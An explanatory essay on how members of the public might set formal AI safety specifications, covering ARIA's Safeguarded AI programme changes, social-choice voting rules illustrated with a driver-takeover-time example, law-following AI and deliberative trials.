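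Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that accepted risk thresholds already exist, dating from the first analyses of nuclear systems in the Cold War. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over decisions about risk and "subverting democratic processes". They say general-purpose AI models used in safety-critical or defence systems should meet the established thresholds. Using these thresholds would be quicker than asking the public to set new ones, and would work for an AI system that runs a reactor. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, whose part in a death may be indirect and difficult to count.

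### ARIA's change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the organisation was supposed to develop would soon exist anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

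Nora Ammann, who had defended guaranteed safe AI against its critics, later succeeded Dalrymple as director. The programme had originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, reports that a timely international consensus on this has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* home page says the plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that progress in AI has since disproved this. Governments would presumably find it harder to require a gatekeeper for models that people already use without one.

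ARIA also dropped a planned call for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. This leaves the public with less to decide. An AI system that runs an electricity grid raises questions about acceptable risk that anyone who depends on the grid can help answer. For security software, the main assumption is the threat model. ARIA requires proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", but its *Safeguarded AI* funding page doesn't mention public input. A separate team will attack each verified system, which could test the threat model as well as the software if the attackers are allowed to go beyond that model. The NRC's mock attackers were not. ARIA had expected to open a call for the £1 million study of social effects around late 2026, but the funding page doesn't list one.

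Ammann considers the choice of assumptions more important than before because, as AI agents produce more proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Ammann hopes the specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

### Which options a society consents to

Brill's team has published the most detailed method for letting the public set AI safety specifications. It uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) had already applied this theory to conflicting human feedback on AI models in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which of several options a society should consent to. Any number of options may pass, including none, whereas an election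 has to produce a winner. Someone later chooses among the options that passed.

Each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. Dong and colleagues then compare several rules:

- Under an *approval threshold*, an option passes if at least a fixed share of people approve of it.
- Under the *disapproval veto core*, a group can block an option if none of its members approve of it and they all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. That share must exceed 1 − *s*/*n*, where *s* is the size of the group and *n* is the number of people.
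- Under the *approval-weighted veto core*, the share must exceed 1 − *s*/*a*, where *a* is the number of people who approve of the option.

The disapproval veto core lets a united minority exclude options in proportion to its size, so 30 per cent of the people can exclude roughly the 30 per cent of options they consider worst.

Suppose ten people have to decide whether an automated car should assume its driver needs 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds to take back control. Assuming 2 seconds lets the car drive itself for longer before it sounds an alarm, and seven people approve of that. The other three know they would react more slowly, so they disapprove of 2 seconds and rank it last.

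A value of 2 seconds passes a majority threshold because 7 out of 10 approve. The disapproval veto core blocks it because the three objectors prefer four of the five values to it, and 4/5 exceeds 1 − 3/10. The approval-weighted version also blocks it, because 4/5 exceeds 1 − 3/7 (about 0.57). The table shows what happens with fewer objectors if everyone else approves.

| People who reject 2 seconds and rank it last | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
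|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admits | Admits (0.8 is below 0.9) | Admits (0.8 is below 0.89) |
| 2 | Admits | Admits (0.8 equals 0.8) | Blocks (0.8 exceeds 0.75) |
| 3 | Admits | Blocks (0.8 exceeds 0.7) | Blocks (0.8 exceeds 0.57) |

With the weighting, objectors can always block an option if they outnumber its supporters, because 1 − *s*/*a* is then negative. Otherwise, an option can pass even if most people reject it, as long as they disagree about what would be better.

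The other fault of the disapproval veto core is that extra objections to an option can get it admitted. Suppose the only choices are 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The three objectors can still block 2 seconds, because they prefer 3/4 of the options to it, which exceeds 0.7. Two more people then join who also reject 2 seconds but dislike 8 even more. The original three are now a quarter of the group, so to block 2 seconds they would have to prefer more than 3/4 of the options to it, and they don't. All five objectors together prefer only 4 and 6 seconds to 2, which is also too few, so 2 seconds is admitted. The weighted rule still blocks it, because the number of supporters has not changed.

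Dong and colleagues also propose a filter that compares the options in pairs. If all ten people accept 6 seconds, this filter removes every value that even one person rejects.

### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 319 sets of AI answers to ethical questions, 600 synthetic votes, nine surveys from political elections, and 60 votes each on kidney allocation and driving dilemmas. The kidney and driving votes came from models of real people's stated priorities.

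In 50 of the votes on AI answers, 115 of the synthetic votes and 37 of the kidney votes, but none of the political or driving votes, the majority threshold admitted an option that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. The disapproval veto core often failed in the opposite way. In 52 of the votes on AI answers and every political, kidney and driving vote, it admitted an option that fewer than half the people approved of. In the median kidney vote, only 8 per cent approved of the least popular option it admitted.

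The approval-weighted version avoided both mistakes by definition. The useful findings are how often the simpler rules failed and that the weighted rule admitted roughly as many options as the majority threshold, so protecting minorities ruled out few additional options. However, nobody in these datasets was choosing an assumption for a safety proof.

The theory also assumes that people rank the options honestly. In the example with five values, suppose the three objectors really consider 10 seconds worse than 2. They then prefer only three of the five values to 2 seconds, and 3/5 is less than 0.7, so they cannot block it. But they can block it if they falsely rank 2 seconds last.

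### Mixtures that everyone accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring every stakeholder to accept the result. Goldberg is a member of Brill's team. The paper's method offers stakeholders mixtures of options, such as sending 90 per cent of requests to a powerful AI model and 10 per cent to a safer one, and asks each stakeholder only for a yes or no. It either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists.

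In one example, three stakeholders score three options, and each option scores below at least one stakeholder's minimum. A mixture that uses the options 25, 60 and 15 per cent of the time gives the stakeholders average scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, which exceed their minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, so all three accept. A proof that no such mixture exists is also useful, because engineers then know to improve the options instead of prolonging the negotiations.

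Averages are less reassuring when the options are safety assumptions. If a quarter of cars assume that drivers can take over in 2 seconds, a driver who needs 5 seconds is in danger in each of those cars. Requiring unanimity also works better for a few organisations than for a nation, because the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, and one person whose minimum requirement is impossible to meet can block any agreement.

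The same ARIA project supported *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which analyses two methods of training AI models on human preferences as if they were voting systems.

### The reasons behind a ranking

All these methods use people's preferences but ignore the reasons for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a preference ordering leaves out reasons, so a disagreement about values looks like a difference in taste. One of the three objectors might reject 2 seconds because they react slowly, and another because they find sudden alarms annoying. The veto core gives both objections the same weight, although most people would probably consider the first more serious.

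Edelman and colleagues would instead use "thick models of value", which are structured representations of what people care about and why. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical. A more familiar remedy is to have people discuss their reasons before they vote. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), supporters of deliberative democracy think that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, and that adding up preferences is not enough. If the objectors explained that they could not take over in time, some of the seven might change their minds, making a veto unnecessary.

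### Using the law as a specification

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by O'Keefe's team, starts from rules that legislatures and courts have already made. A law-following AI system would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper traces this idea to the law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law.

ARIA helped fund a workshop on the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025, which more than forty scholars attended. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the case for it, which is that democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate source of limits than a company's moral principles and are usually more precise, and that courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

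The workshop also discussed drawbacks. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An AI system that obeyed every rule could also give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. Someone would have to decide how strictly the system should obey and whether it should follow the wording of a law or its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, so laws written for people may not cover them.

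The law also often requires only "reasonable" behaviour, which raises the same problem that Mobileye and the NRC faced. One proposal from the workshop would make reasonableness measurable by treating an AI system as unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, who do the same thing. Nobody would have to choose a number, and the standard would become stricter as AI systems became safer. It would be lenient at first, though, because the average for driving includes people who are drunk or asleep. Britain's "careful and competent" driver is a more demanding standard.

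### Trials with real participants

Ovadya's team has the task closest to ARIA's original aim. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page, the team designs deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications and coordinates their implementation. The foundation counts more than 30 intensive deliberations that the team's members have designed or led for governments and public utilities, but the page reports no results from the work on specifications. None of the six teams appears to have published a trial in which members of the public set a formal specification. One of the projects has also left its original host. The Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* announces that a new organisation, Arq, will continue the centre's work on advanced AI.

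Other organisations have asked the public about AI in less technical terms. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as initial steps. In October 2025 Stanford researchers held a deliberation on Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, and the researchers compared their results with those of control groups.

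Such exercises can show which rules people support after discussion. To set a specification, participants would also have to choose quantities, such as the steepness of a risk curve. Organisers could make this easier by asking about consequences, for example whether participants preferred the original electricity system or the redesigned one.

Researchers have also tried replacing the participants with AI. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses records from a 2017 deliberation about two South Korean nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built AI agents from participants' answers to the first survey, put them through the same process and compared them with the real panel at each stage. They also compared simulated citizens with national surveys and tested whether the mismatch persisted with other AI models and other ways of describing the citizens. A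 good simulation could help organisers find confusing questions before a real deliberation, but it could not replace consent, because the people it imitates have not agreed to the result.

Even a successful public deliberation may have no effect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule that turns stakeholders' preferences into an outcome, and observes that current systems often ignore those preferences or have no way to receive them. ARIA can fund better methods but cannot make AI companies use them, and frontier AI laws let developers set most thresholds.

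### Votes and facts

A vote can settle how much risk is acceptable, but not factual questions such as how hard cars brake or how fast drivers react. If seven out of ten people vote to assume that drivers react within 2 seconds, slower drivers will still take longer than that.

Advocates of public input can reply that the two questions can be separated. Suppose measurements show that 90 per cent of drivers take back control within 4 seconds and 99 per cent within 8. The public could decide what share of drivers the car must allow for, and engineers would look up the corresponding time. A panel that chose 99 per cent would set the time at 8 seconds without knowing anything about reaction times.

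This is a good division of work, but it leaves engineers with some choices that affect the public, such as whether to measure alert or half-asleep drivers and how much margin to add when they have few measurements. Ammann's plan includes tools that would help people audit these choices by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Who writes the list of options

Someone also has to draft the options, and under the disapproval veto core the number of options can decide the result. If the ten people had only three values to choose from, the three objectors would prefer two of them to 2 seconds, but they could no longer block it because 2/3 is less than 0.7. If the list had eleven values, a single objector who ranked 2 seconds last could block it, because 10/11 exceeds 0.9. An organiser could therefore remove a minority's veto by shortening the list, or give one person a veto by adding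 values that hardly differ. The approval-weighted version is also vulnerable, since the three objectors keep their veto with three values but lose it with two.

Dong and colleagues' definitions offer a partial solution, because they also cover continuous ranges. If people could choose any time from 2 to 10 seconds, three objectors who always preferred a longer time could block every value below 4.4 seconds that they all rejected. Nobody could move that cutoff, which is 30 per cent of the way up the range, by adding or removing individual values. But somebody still chooses where the range ends. If it ran from 2 to 20 seconds, the same three objectors could block values up to 7.4 seconds. Participants should therefore be able to question the range before they vote.

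### People who cannot take part

A veto protects only people who can vote. If the three slow drivers lived in a country that imported the cars, the other seven would unanimously approve 2 seconds, and no rule would block it.

Organisers can reach some people abroad. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes Global Dialogues, which the organisation launched in February 2025 to find out what people around the world want from AI. It also turns their wishes into tests that AI companies and governments can use. People in other countries can express their views this way, but they get no veto. The importing country could provide one by requiring a longer time before it admitted the cars, but small countries may depend on another authority's approval, as some will under Regulation 185.

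People who are not yet born cannot be consulted, but a risk curve partly protects them because its yearly limit on deaths applies equally in 2080 and today, while it remains in force. A fixed date for reviewing the specification would also let them change it once they were old enough to vote, for example by replacing a 2-second assumption in a car's software. No later vote can undo an accident that has already killed thousands of people, so the first voters need to be most cautious about the largest accidents on the curve.
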